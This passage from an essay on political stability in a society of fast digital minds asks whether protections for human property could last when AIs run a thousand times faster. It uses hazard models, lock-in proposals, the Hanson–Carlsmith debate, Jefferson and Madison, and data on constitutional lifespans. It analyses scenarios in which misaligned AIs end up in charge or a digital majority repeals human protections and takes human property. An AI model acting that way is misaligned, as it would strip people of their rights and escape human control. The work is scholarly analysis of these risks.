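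For these reasons, a single speed-up factor probably can't describe all of politics. The interpretation of a financial right might change hundreds of times faster than it does now, while control of land and electricity changes only a few times faster.

### Evidence from 2026

AI companies report rapid change in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Commenting on a report about OpenAI's research staff, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says that coding agents took off there in 2026, and he treats this as typical of the industry. Software research is about as close to purely digital work as any human organisation gets, so a high *f* should show up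 there first. But the share of code that a model writes does not measure how much sooner the research is finished, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

The wider economy shows little sign of the same acceleration. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that GDP growth has been average, that unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. The bottleneck view predicts this combination of fast change in AI development and ordinary growth. Hanson's 2001 model also predicts it for the period before machines replace workers on a large scale, so it does not count against his forecast for an em economy. The risk to human property depends mostly on how fast laws or alliances would change among digital minds, which neither the companies'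 reports nor the growth figures measure.

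## The view that digital societies could be more stable than human ones

A society whose members think quickly would not necessarily change its rulers or laws often. Human institutions end partly because the people who run them grow old and die, and their successors have different ideas. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, points out that digital people need not age or die, and that their surroundings need not wear out as long as someone keeps the server running. A digital judge who respected human property at the start could still be in office, with the same views, 50,000 subjective years later.

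Bostrom and Shulman warned that upheavals might speed up along with digital minds, but they also think advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable. They suggest "treaty bots", AIs whose job is to enforce a permanent treaty, constitution or law. For example, exact copies of one mind committed to minority rights could do all the enforcing, and humans would be one such minority in a mostly digital society.

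*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. It defines "lock-in" as some important feature of the future going from uncertain to largely settled for a very long time. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years. It says much less about how likely anyone is to do so.

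### How far the hazard has to fall

Caplan's calculation held the risk per generation fixed and let speed multiply the generations. A more stable design would lower the risk itself. If *h* is the hazard, or chance of failure, per subjective year, the chance that a protection survives *T* calendar years at speed *s* is approximately

*e*^(−*hsT*)

Since the risk per calendar year depends only on the product of *h* and *s*, a thousandfold speed-up doesn't increase it if the hazard per subjective year falls a thousandfold. If the hazard falls further, humans are safer in the fast society than they would have been in a slow one.

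The table is based on a protection for human property that would last 500 years on average if the hazard stayed at its human level. That would give it a 90% chance of surviving any given fifty years.

| Fall in hazard per subjective year | Average life in subjective years | Average life in calendar years at *s* = 1,000 | Chance of surviving 50 calendar years at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.5 | effectively zero |
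| 10 times | 5,000 | 5 | 0.005% |
| 100 times | 50,000 | 50 | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 500,000 | 500 | 90% |
| 10,000 times | 5 million | 5,000 | 99% |

At *s* = 1,000, a protection that lasted a million subjective years on average would have a 95% chance of lasting the remaining fifty years of a thirty-year-old woman who lives to eighty. The "millions of years" in *AGI and Lock-in* are calendar years, which would be billions of subjective years at that speed. If that claim is even roughly right, speed makes little difference to whether a protection lasts a human lifetime.

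### Where the reduction would come from

Immortality alone would not come close to a thousandfold reduction in instability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four reasons why governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives the example of Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking it was terrible in many ways, and would not use violence to hold it together.

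But they also report Anders Sandberg's finding that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. If the average dictator now rules for ten years, for example, four more would mean that his chance of losing power in any given year fell by less than a third. The two findings are compatible, because a dictator can lose power for many reasons while his ideology survives until a successor abandons it.

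Most of the reduction would therefore have to come from preventing invasions and rebellions. Coups usually need soldiers or police who join in or stand aside, and loyal AIs in those jobs would do neither. *AGI and Lock-in* addresses threats from outsiders by assuming an institution with uncontested military and economic power, such as a world government. That is a much stronger assumption than digital minds living a long time.

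The enforcers might also change their minds over 50,000 subjective years of experience. The proposed solution is to restart an enforcer from its original state whenever it has to make an important decision. If it restarted every subjective week, it would never have more than a week's experience since the state its makers approved, however fast the society around it ran. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

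Random computing errors are a smaller problem. A faster society performs more operations in a calendar year, but the extra hardware needed to control errors grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. If each added layer of checking cut the error rate tenfold, a thousandfold speed-up would need three more layers.

A restarted enforcer would still have to judge a world that had changed over thousands of subjective years. Someone would have to explain the changes to it, and the content or presentation of the explanation could alter its judgement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest consulting several copies that have heard the evidence in different orders. A very cautious institution could also refuse to consider troublesome arguments, or halt technological progress. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out every source of drift, and they are especially confident about stability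 for millions of years on Earth because a completely stagnant civilisation could last that long. However, stability for one human lifetime could require 50,000 subjective years of stagnation, and few digital minds might agree to that.

Loyal enforcers also need to know whom to obey. Shulman notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that presidents, congresses and supreme courts in Latin America have sometimes opposed one another, and the army has settled the dispute by choosing a side. Exact copies would at least all choose the same side, but it might be the wrong one for humans.

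### Communities that reset

Karnofsky describes another way to keep a digital community stable. Whoever sets up its virtual environment could program the environment and its inhabitants to return to an earlier state if certain things changed, such as who was in power or which religion was dominant. The reset would undo a successful coup. At *s* = 1,000, a coup that lasted a subjective year before the reset would take less than nine hours of calendar time, so it could begin and end while people outside were asleep.

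Those nine hours could still be long enough to do lasting harm to humans. A reset would restore the digital community's records, but it would not revive anyone who had been killed or recover money already spent elsewhere. The program would also have to detect the change it was supposed to prevent. A new ruler is easy to detect, but gradual erosion is harder, such as when courts slowly narrow the meaning of a law that protects human property without the law being repealed.

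Someone outside could also hack or destroy the server. Karnofsky replies that after a long period of space settlement, the server might be light years from anyone who wanted to attack it. Distance would not protect a community that shares its laws and economy with humans on Earth.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own series and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it, not a detailed technical report. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Shulman, who also co-wrote the treaty-bot proposal, and MacAskill's section on AGI-based institutions summarises *AGI and Lock-in*. The view therefore rests on the work of a few people, and nobody has tested it on a working institution.

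### Building the institutions before fast politics begins

Even a perfectly stable institution cannot protect humans from an upheaval that happens before it exists. Suppose again that, until someone builds a more stable institution, protections for human property last 500 subjective years on average. At *s* = 1,000, the chance of losing them is 4% with a calendar week's delay, 15% with a month's, and 86% with a year's. If humans lose their property before the new institution exists, it might protect the new owners instead.

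Bostrom and Shulman say that institutions to regulate dangerous AI innovations may have to be in place early in the transition to advanced AI, "if not before". But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that highly stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since AIs with the right characteristics could take longer to develop. People would also have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AIs reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. They think misaligned AIs could end up in charge if AGI spreads before anyone solves this problem.

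Negotiation could cause further delay. Treaty bots might enforce an agreement between humans and digital minds, but Bostrom and Shulman are less sure how much AI would help the parties reach one. Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the bot. If humans have to check this themselves, it will take calendar time.

The institution could last even if it were imperfect at first. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period carries a 1% risk of failure. Because each period is twice as long as the one before, the thirteenth would be under way after 50,000 years, and the chance of surviving all thirteen would be 88%. If the risk stayed at 1% per decade, surviving all 5,000 decades would be practically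 impossible.

If digital minds established lasting institutions while running at *s* = 1,000, the first ten subjective years would take less than four calendar days, and the first seventy less than four weeks. Speed would shorten the fragile early period, but it would also leave most humans almost no time to influence what became permanent. Human leaders have a selfish reason to start sooner, because *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that they may need very stable institutions just to keep their power, or even survive, for the rest of their natural lives. Much of the work would be the same for any high level of stability, so once they had achieved that much, a few more orders of magnitude might take little extra effort.

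### Rivals that do not bind themselves

A society that binds itself to fixed rules might lose out to societies that don't. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread almost everywhere, although nobody had chosen that outcome for humanity. He thinks uncontrolled competition could make digital minds evolve rapidly, since they might be easy to copy and modify.

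Fast growth would make small handicaps matter sooner. Suppose two digital societies start out equal, and one doubles its economy every 30 days while the other, which bans some profitable practices, takes 40. The first would be eight times as large after one calendar year and nearly seventy times as large after two. If the doubling times were 15 and 20 years, the gap after one year would be about 1%. Bostrom and Shulman add that a society with access to resources in space could quickly dwarf those without it, and might then need only a small share of its resources to coerce them.

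How serious this objection is depends on how much the rules hold a society back. Stopping all research would be a crippling handicap, but sparing human property might be a very small one. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a compromise that gives humans 0.01% of all resources, which they think could be at least 90% as good, by ordinary human standards, as getting everything. If giving up that share slowed growth by 0.01%, a rival that gave humans nothing would be only about 0.2% larger after two years of monthly doublings. The objection is therefore much stronger against freezing a whole society than against permanently protecting its human minority.

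Assadi names three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the outcome: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or weapons that favour defence so heavily that a society can safely ignore its rivals. He finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them. MacAskill writes in the Forethought essay that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, but he thinks advanced technology could make a defensive advantage permanent.

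### Tyranny and early mistakes

The methods that could protect humans could also be used to oppress them. Bostrom and Shulman give both minority rights and tyrannical rule as examples of what copied enforcers might uphold. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill also thinks a future dictator might not need to watch his subjects, because he could have them designed to support him.

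At *s* = 1,000, even a mistake that humans corrected after one calendar year would have lasted a thousand years for the digital minds living under it. MacAskill also worries that well-meaning societies might end moral progress. If that progress depends on new generations growing up with different views, people who can choose their successors' values might stop it by passing on the values they already hold.

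Bostrom and Shulman warn against making "too many specific permanent choices early", particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them. They would rather ensure there is enough opportunity for careful reflection and let its results shape the long-term future. This is hard to reconcile with the need to protect humans before politics speeds up. One compromise would be to make only a few protections permanent and leave everything else open. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman wants a large supermajority to approve the motives of AI police and soldiers, which would make it harder for one faction to choose what becomes permanent.

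Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But if digital minds voted every four subjective years at *s* = 1,000, they would hold 12,500 elections in fifty calendar years. For a protection for humans to have a 90% chance of surviving all of them, the risk of repeal at each election would have to be below 1 in 100,000.

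## The view that later generations may change the norms they inherit

A permanent protection for humans would bind digital minds who had no part in agreeing to it. At *s* = 1,000, with 25 subjective years to a generation, about 40 new digital generations would inherit the rule each calendar year, and about 2,000 would inherit it over the fifty years that a thirty-year-old woman might rely on it. Hanson thinks the old have always been overtaken by successors with different values, and that this would only happen faster. An older argument, from the founding of the United States, is that no one has the right to bind later generations.

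### Many generations of change in one lifetime

Hanson's 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the dangers of advanced AI, starts from three long trends. Humanity's power over its surroundings has grown. That growth has sped up, mostly in big jumps such as the arrival of farming and then industry. Values have also changed, and they changed faster whenever power grew faster. This change happened mainly through genes at first and now happens mainly through culture. Because people live at least as long as their ancestors did, they see more change in a lifetime. They grow old among younger people who are more powerful than they are and hold values they dislike.

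Hanson took a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon fear machines that outdo humans at everything and have no reason to negotiate with them. He replaced the machines with "descendants" to show that the worry does not depend on AI, and the passage still made sense.

Hanson argued in 2023 that culture changes in step with growth. This leads to the same conflict, because people alive during a speed-up would share the world with descendants whose values they would reject, and so he called a peaceful retirement "far from assured". If each decade held a millennium of cultural change, as he supposed, the woman of thirty would live through 5,000 years of it by the age of eighty. Hanson still thinks her property would be safer in a whole society of changing minds than under a single AI that suddenly took over.

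The comparison with ordinary history is weak in one respect. A human today overlaps with perhaps six or seven generations, and people she knew raised many of their members. The young also expect to be old one day. At *s* = 1,000, she would overlap with 2,000 digital generations, and after the first few weeks almost all of their members might never have dealt with a human.

### Hanson's case for letting descendants choose

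Hanson calls central powers that try to prevent unwanted changes in values "value totalitarians". He thinks they would give up economic growth to control what their descendants care about, just as political totalitarians give it up to keep political control. He doubts they could succeed. Success would require AI with a transparent design, in which someone can specify the goals, to arrive early and work efficiently. It would also require either that every team building AI choose good values, or that the first successful team choose them and then stop all the others. Hanson distrusts the concentration of power this would take, though he admits the option deserves consideration.

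He also suspects that most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world, if they had understood what was coming. A permanent human veto over digital politics would resemble that vote, and the humans would have had a thousandth as much time to think as the digital minds they were overruling.

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson (2023) argues that AIs are literally our descendants. He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of both a person and their successors, and culture has made up most of this for at least ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AIs their laughter, friendship, law and democracy, which AIs will pass on to the AIs they build. Natural selection favours instincts that help even very strange descendants, so he thinks fighting AIs would be an evolutionary mistake.

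Natural selection is a poor guide to what people owe one another, and the survival of a woman's culture won't give her an income if her dividends stop. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's own view that inherited values change quickly. If he is right, the respect for law that the first AIs learn from humans may not last through forty generations.

The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment online objects that calling a computer virus our child would not oblige anyone to treat it as one. Hanson needs to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. One reader of the post thinks his argument works for ems, which would start with human values because they copy human brains, but not for AIs whose makers have to instil values from scratch. His argument would then have less force if the first fast minds are not ems, as now seems likely.

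### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith replies to Hanson in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI. He takes Hanson to be saying that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments, violate property rights or make the future worthless. If so, people who fear AIs more are merely favoring their own group.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this enough. Employers may train AIs to fit into the human economy, but that doesn't mean the AIs will care about what humans care about. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power.

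He is more interested in the claim that future humans would be just as alien. If it is true, and our descendants would create a world we would find worthless even after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over it, which is the opposite of what Hanson recommends.

Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks failed to replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values, even minds bent on maximising suffering. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have wanted later people to abolish it. But Hanson denies that reasoning has much to do with how values change. He thinks the Greeks might still be horrified by us however much we explained,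 and that we should expect to feel the same about our successors.

Carlsmith also denies that steering future values amounts to brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and someone diverts it to a button that will create another, they haven't tampered with either mind. He is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling future values and wants people who work on AI to take that discomfort seriously. In a fast digital society, the boulder example would soon stop applying. Humans might choose the first digital minds, but at *s* = 1,000 those minds could be raising a new generation nine days later. To keep steering, humans would have to interfere with minds that already existed.

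Much of this dispute is about facts. Evidence could show how closely values follow growth, whether AIs trained on human culture keep human values, and whether laws restrain a group that holds most of the power. It could also show whether digital minds would take sides against humans as a group. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay attributes to Hanson the view that they would not, and compares them to clever people, who could gang up on everyone else but share little besides cleverness. How much past change came from reasoning is also partly a factual question, although Carlsmith notes that deciding which changes count as rational may not be. None of these facts would settle whether a digital generation wrongs anyone by repealing a protection it inherited.

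### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison of September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take its produce for a time. Jefferson argued that if a man could burden his land with debts that his successors had to pay, he could consume in his own lifetime what the land would yield for generations after him. He concluded that a generation has no more right to do this than one man.

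To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson imagined a society in which everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. Its members could take on a 34-year debt at 21, but only a one-year debt at 54. In a real society people are born and die all the time, so he turned to a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. With 23,994 births a year, the table implied a constant population of 617,703, of whom 348,417 were over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then most of the people who could have agreed to a law are dead, so Jefferson concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires after 19 years.

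Digital minds would have different mortality tables. If they aged and died as humans do, but in subjective time, half the adults at *s* = 1,000 would be dead within a week. If they never died, Jefferson's limit would never be reached. Jefferson also assumed a constant population. In one that grew quickly, newcomers could outnumber the original voters while all the original voters were still alive. The table extends his rule to that case by assuming that a law lapses once the people who were adults when it passed are no longer a majority.

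| Whose turnover sets the limit | How long a law lasts | Renewals needed in 50 calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds that age and die in subjective time, *s* = 1,000 | 7 days | about 2,600 |
| Digital minds that never die but double in number every month | 1 month | about 600, if growth could last |
| Humans, at Buffon's death rates | 19 years | 2 |
| Digital minds that never die, in a constant population | for ever | none |

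In a mostly digital society, a simple count of adults would put humans on the digital majority's schedule. If a protection for human property then had to be renewed every week, and each renewal had a 99% chance of success, the protection would have only about a 59% chance of lasting one calendar year.

Jefferson considered the reply that later generations are free anyway because they can repeal any law they dislike. He thought this untrue in practice because legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them and bribery corrupts them, so an unwanted law can survive for a long time. The same obstacles would help humans in a digital society if their protections stayed in force until repealed, but would endanger them if those protections lapsed unless renewed.

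### Madison's reply

Madison saw this danger when he replied to Jefferson in February 1790. He argued that under Jefferson's plan, the obstacles to passing oppressive new laws would also block the renewal of existing laws. If a legislature missed the deadline, most property rights would lapse, and people who wanted to restore them would fight with people who wanted to divide property differently. Even the possibility of this would lower the value of property as each deadline approached. A constitution that came up for revision so often would also lose the respect people give to old institutions.

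Madison also argued that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. He held that people who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe something in return, and that they meet this obligation by carrying out the wishes of the dead. Some debts are incurred mainly for the benefit of people not yet born, and he thought the American debt of his day might be one. His condition was that the living should not owe more than their predecessors had advanced to them.

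Digital minds would inherit hardware, power stations and the science behind both, and ems would also owe their minds to the humans they were copied from. Compared with this inheritance, the 0.01% of all resources that digital minds would give up in the compromise Bostrom and Shulman discuss is small. But at *s* = 1,000, each calendar year would add a thousand years of digital work. Before long, most of what a digital generation enjoyed would have come from earlier digital generations, and it could reasonably claim that digital minds had already given humans enough in return.

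Madison based the authority of laws in general on tacit consent. He argued that people accept established laws unless they expressly dissent, because otherwise each new adult would have to approve every law afresh. Digital minds' silence is weaker evidence of consent if somebody designed them to like the rules they were born under, or if they have nowhere else to go. A copy of an em that voted for a protection also remembers voting for it, so it is hard to see why the copy should count as a new generation.

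### Binding oneself and binding others

Modern defenders of entrenched constitutions often cite the example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. In *Ulysses Rebound*, Rothwell (2025) gives several versions of this idea, which philosophers call precommitment. Friedrich Hayek described a constitution as Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk, and in 1979 the philosopher Jon Elster suggested that periodic elections protect voters against their own impulsiveness.

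Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a government can rest on consent if a constitutional convention has pre-empted the consent of everyone who comes later. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a way of deciding. If every vote could reopen the voting rules, later generations would be less able to govern themselves. This defends fixed procedures well, but a digital legislature could function without protecting anyone's dividends. A guaranteed human vote or right to a hearing is closer to what Holmes had in mind.

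In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) explains why he changed his mind about political self-binding. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Humans who wrote a rule to restrain digital minds would be binding others, and so would the first digital generation if it wrote the rule, because the rule would bind the 1,999 generations that followed in the next fifty years.

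The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the best-known critic of the comparison with Ulysses, and Kis sets out the objections he makes in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). Ulysses was one man who knew he would soon lose his reason, whereas members of a political community disagree in good faith. When the majority changes, there is no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as the community's real one. Ulysses also gave his crew exact orders, while judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret broad principles for themselves. Waldron thinks a delay would guard against a temporary panic and still leave the majority in charge.

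Digital minds at *s* = 1,000 would not need a long delay to get over a panic, because an hour would give them six subjective weeks. A lasting change of opinion is harder to dismiss than a panic. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One calendar year after its founding, a digital society would have had a thousand subjective years to think about property owned by humans. To trust the founders' judgement over their successors', one would need evidence that judgement had got worse in the meantime, perhaps because rivalry had rewarded greed.

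Kis defends precommitment without assuming that people will become irrational. He notes that Waldron's objections would apply equally to elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. Representatives are also a small group who use their own judgement and may disagree with most voters. Kis thinks people can have good reason to commit themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions. An entrenched protection for humans might meet that standard, because a digital majority that stood to gain from taking human property would be a poor judge of whether to take it.

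### When the protected party is still alive

Jefferson and Madison argued mainly about what the dead may demand. The woman who lives on her investments is alive, so on Jefferson's principle she is one of the people to whom the earth belongs. He wrote that a person's land stops being his when he dies. A protection that ended when she died would therefore not let the dead rule the living, but giving her heirs the right to collect dividends forever would.

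Jefferson's other remarks are less helpful to her. He wanted any amount still unpaid under a contract after 19 years to be void, even if the creditor was alive. He compared the holders of old privileges, even those who had paid for them, to people who had unknowingly bought something from a seller with no right to sell it. On this view, compensating them would be generous but not required. A digital legislature could use the same argument to deny that it owed human shareholders compensation.

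She would have a stronger claim if the protection were part of a bargain. Suppose humans gave digital minds legal rights and control of some power stations in return for a promise of protection for life. She would then need to show only that the digital signatories had made the promise and that humans had kept their side, not that the signatories were wiser than their successors. Madison treated laws containing irrevocable commitments as a separate class, and thought Jefferson's rule needed exceptions for them in both theory and practice.

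If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans and had careers lasting a subjective century, all the digital signatories would have retired within 36 days. Later digital minds would face a claim based on a promise they had never made. If a human signed the agreement at thirty and invoked it at sixty, it would be 30,000 years old by the digital minds' count. Jefferson, who regarded generations as being as independent of one another as nations are, would probably have released the later minds. Madison would have asked whether they still benefited from what humans had handed over. If the digital signatories never died or retired, each could be held to its own word, and much of the difficulty would disappear.

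Kis's account of self-government gives her a claim that does not depend on a promise. He argues that a community governs itself only if its laws treat every citizen with equal concern and respect. Otherwise it splits into a group that rules and a group that obeys. A digital majority that took the property of its human minority would fail this standard however many generations had passed. Humans who held 2,000 digital generations to a rule that served only humans might fail it too. A protection that covers particular living people and places little burden on others is therefore easier to defend than a broad or permanent one. But each new human child would need the same protection, and if every birth extended it by another eighty years, it would become the perpetual law that Jefferson rejected.

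## How long constitutions, treaties and norms have lasted

Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation and the example of one upheaval per century were both guesses. The best measured rates from history are for national constitutions, because people usually write these to last and historians can find the dates when countries replaced them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to identify every written constitution adopted by an independent state since 1789. They found 792 and estimated that half of constitutions end by age 18.

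### What the study counted

The study treats a document as a constitution if it has that name or an equivalent such as "Basic Law", if it has the status of highest law, or if it creates or suspends a legislature or executive. A constitution ends when a government replaces or formally suspends it. Amendments do not end it if the country follows the constitution's own amendment procedure. The American framers ignored the procedure in the Articles of Confederation, so their new Constitution counts as a replacement.

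By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of the constitutions and suspended another 82. The remaining 192 were still in force, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would make constitutions look shorter-lived than they are, because many of the longest-lasting ones would be missing. Elkins and colleagues therefore used event-history analysis, which treats each surviving constitution's age in 2006 as its minimum lifespan.

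Constitutions lasted 17 years on average, and about 7% ended within two years. Only 19% lasted fifty years, although another passage in the paper gives 25%. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

Later work usually gives the typical lifespan as 19 years. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) describes this as the average predicted age at which a constitution ends. The *Conclusion* (2012) of the book-length version of the study points out that this happens to match the term Jefferson calculated from a mortality table. The publisher's description of that book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), instead states that only half of constitutions last more than nine years, as does Hirschl's review, *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law* (2010). The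 nine-year figure does not fit the survival estimates in the 2007 paper. It may leave out constitutions that were still in force, or it may be a mistake for nineteen.

The Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data*, which Elkins and Ginsburg have kept extending, now covers changes up to 2025. The project counts more than 3,500 constitutional events since 1789. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones used its data in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025) to calculate how long constitutions have lasted in three regions, counting those still in force at their present age. The mean was 43 years in Western Europe and North America, 52 in Oceania, and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. None of the 25 countries in the first group has written a new constitution this century.

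Jones also finds that many countries have replaced their constitutions less often since 1945. Spain's eleven earlier constitutions lasted 12 years on average, and its two later ones have averaged 29. Elkins and colleagues found the opposite trend worldwide, with an average lifespan of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 since. Both findings can be right, because Jones leaves out Africa and Asia, where many new states wrote their first constitutions after 1945. There is no clear sign that constitutions are lasting longer worldwide.

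### Age and design

Elkins and colleagues thought the risk could rise as a constitution ages, because it may fit its society less well. Germany's 1871 constitution, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. But the risk could also fall, because people may become attached to the constitution and learn to recognise when a government breaks it. In the 2007 paper, the risk peaked at around ten years and again at around thirty-five, and did not clearly decline until almost fifty.

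In the later book, the risk that a constitution ends has a single peak. According to a passage in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), about 27 in 1,000 constitutions end each year at age fifteen, and about 20 in 1,000 at age fifty. These rates look too low. Even if the risk were 27 in 1,000 from the start, 60% of constitutions would still be in force at age nineteen. The evidence that the risk falls after the early decades is therefore better than the evidence for its exact level.

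Among design features, ease of amendment had the largest effect on how long a constitution lasted. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. At a constant hazard, those figures correspond to annual risks of 0.7% and 4.1%, a nearly sixfold difference. That difference would matter a great deal to any human country, but offsetting a speed-up of *s* = 1,000 would require a thousandfold reduction in risk.

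Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could review laws against them. Public ratification helped them last in democracies but not in dictatorships. Long constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, although Elkins and colleagues had expected them to be too rigid. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that people who can agree on details already trust one another, that detail makes breaches clearer, and that groups who win specific promises have a reason to defend the document. If the first explanation is right and trust produces both detail and stability, adding clauses without that trust may achieve nothing.

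The finding on amendment is awkward for anyone who wants to protect humans permanently, because flexible constitutions last partly by changing what they contain. Norway has changed its constitution 316 times since November 1814. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*, count 114 provisions that the Dutch changed in 1848 alone, so many that some people regard the result as a new constitution. Such changes can help a minority, as when Norway amended its constitution in 1851 to lift a ban on Jews entering the country. But a digital legislature could also keep a constitution in force for thousands of subjective years while removing the clause that protects human property.

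A country can also replace its constitution without changing much. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006 and remained authoritarian throughout. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, so a new constitution usually keeps a good deal of the old one. Colombia, by contrast, went through several changes of regime under a single constitution.

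If a constitution has a median life of 19 years and the same risk of ending each year, it has a 60% chance of ending within a 25-year generation. That is 120 times the 0.5% risk Caplan supposed, though the comparison exaggerates the danger to property because many new constitutions keep the old property rules. Still, it makes Caplan's figure seem less alarmist, since the risk per generation would be higher than his if only one replacement in a hundred led to expropriation.

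### Treaties and unwritten norms

Lifespan is a less useful measure for treaties, because one country can leave while the treaty remains in force for the others. Many treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period, which is three months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a year for the Paris climate agreement. The United States left the Paris agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, after an election had changed the party in power. For a human who relies on a treaty with digital minds, whether the digital side stays in it matters more than how long the treaty lasts.

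Unwritten norms have no date of repeal, so it is hard to tell when one has ended. A violation alone does not show that it has. Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s and the Syrian government used them in the 2010s, yet nearly every country still belongs to the convention that bans them. A more worrying sign is that violations stop causing objections, which can happen gradually.

Even very old norms can end quickly. Laws had accepted slavery for about four thousand years before most of the Americas abolished it in little more than a century, ending with Brazil in 1888. Abolition was a moral advance, but slaveholders lost what they saw as a very old property right. This is one case, chosen because it is dramatic, and many ancient norms, such as those against murder and theft, are still in force.

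### Promises to a smaller party

A protection for humans would be closer to a treaty between two peoples, one growing much faster than the other, than to most constitutions, which bind a government to its own citizens. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871. Its population rose from under 4 million in 1790 to nearly 39 million in 1870, and settlers wanted land that the treaties had reserved for Native peoples.

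In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States set aside the Black Hills for the Sioux and agreed that any later surrender of reservation land would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874. Congress took the hills in 1877, relying on an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed. The promise had lasted nine years, equivalent to a little over three calendar days at *s* = 1,000.

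The government had little reason to break its promise while few settlers wanted the hills, but gold gave it one. The demanding consent rule did not protect the Sioux, because the government it was meant to restrain had the power to ignore it. Promises to protect human property could fail in the same way. A field beside a power station might be worth little to digital minds at first and a great deal after their economy had doubled a dozen times.

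A promise can keep some legal force long after the stronger party has broken it. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the United States owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 it held that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in Oklahoma, which rested on nineteenth-century treaties. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Comparative Constitutional Law*, describe a similar sequence in Claire Charters's study of three countries. Official respect for indigenous peoples' sovereignty was followed by a retreat from enforceable obligations, then by an expansion of rights and a political backlash against it. At *s* = 1,000, a subjective century of waiting for a court would take five weeks of calendar time, but a human could lose her home and income in those weeks.

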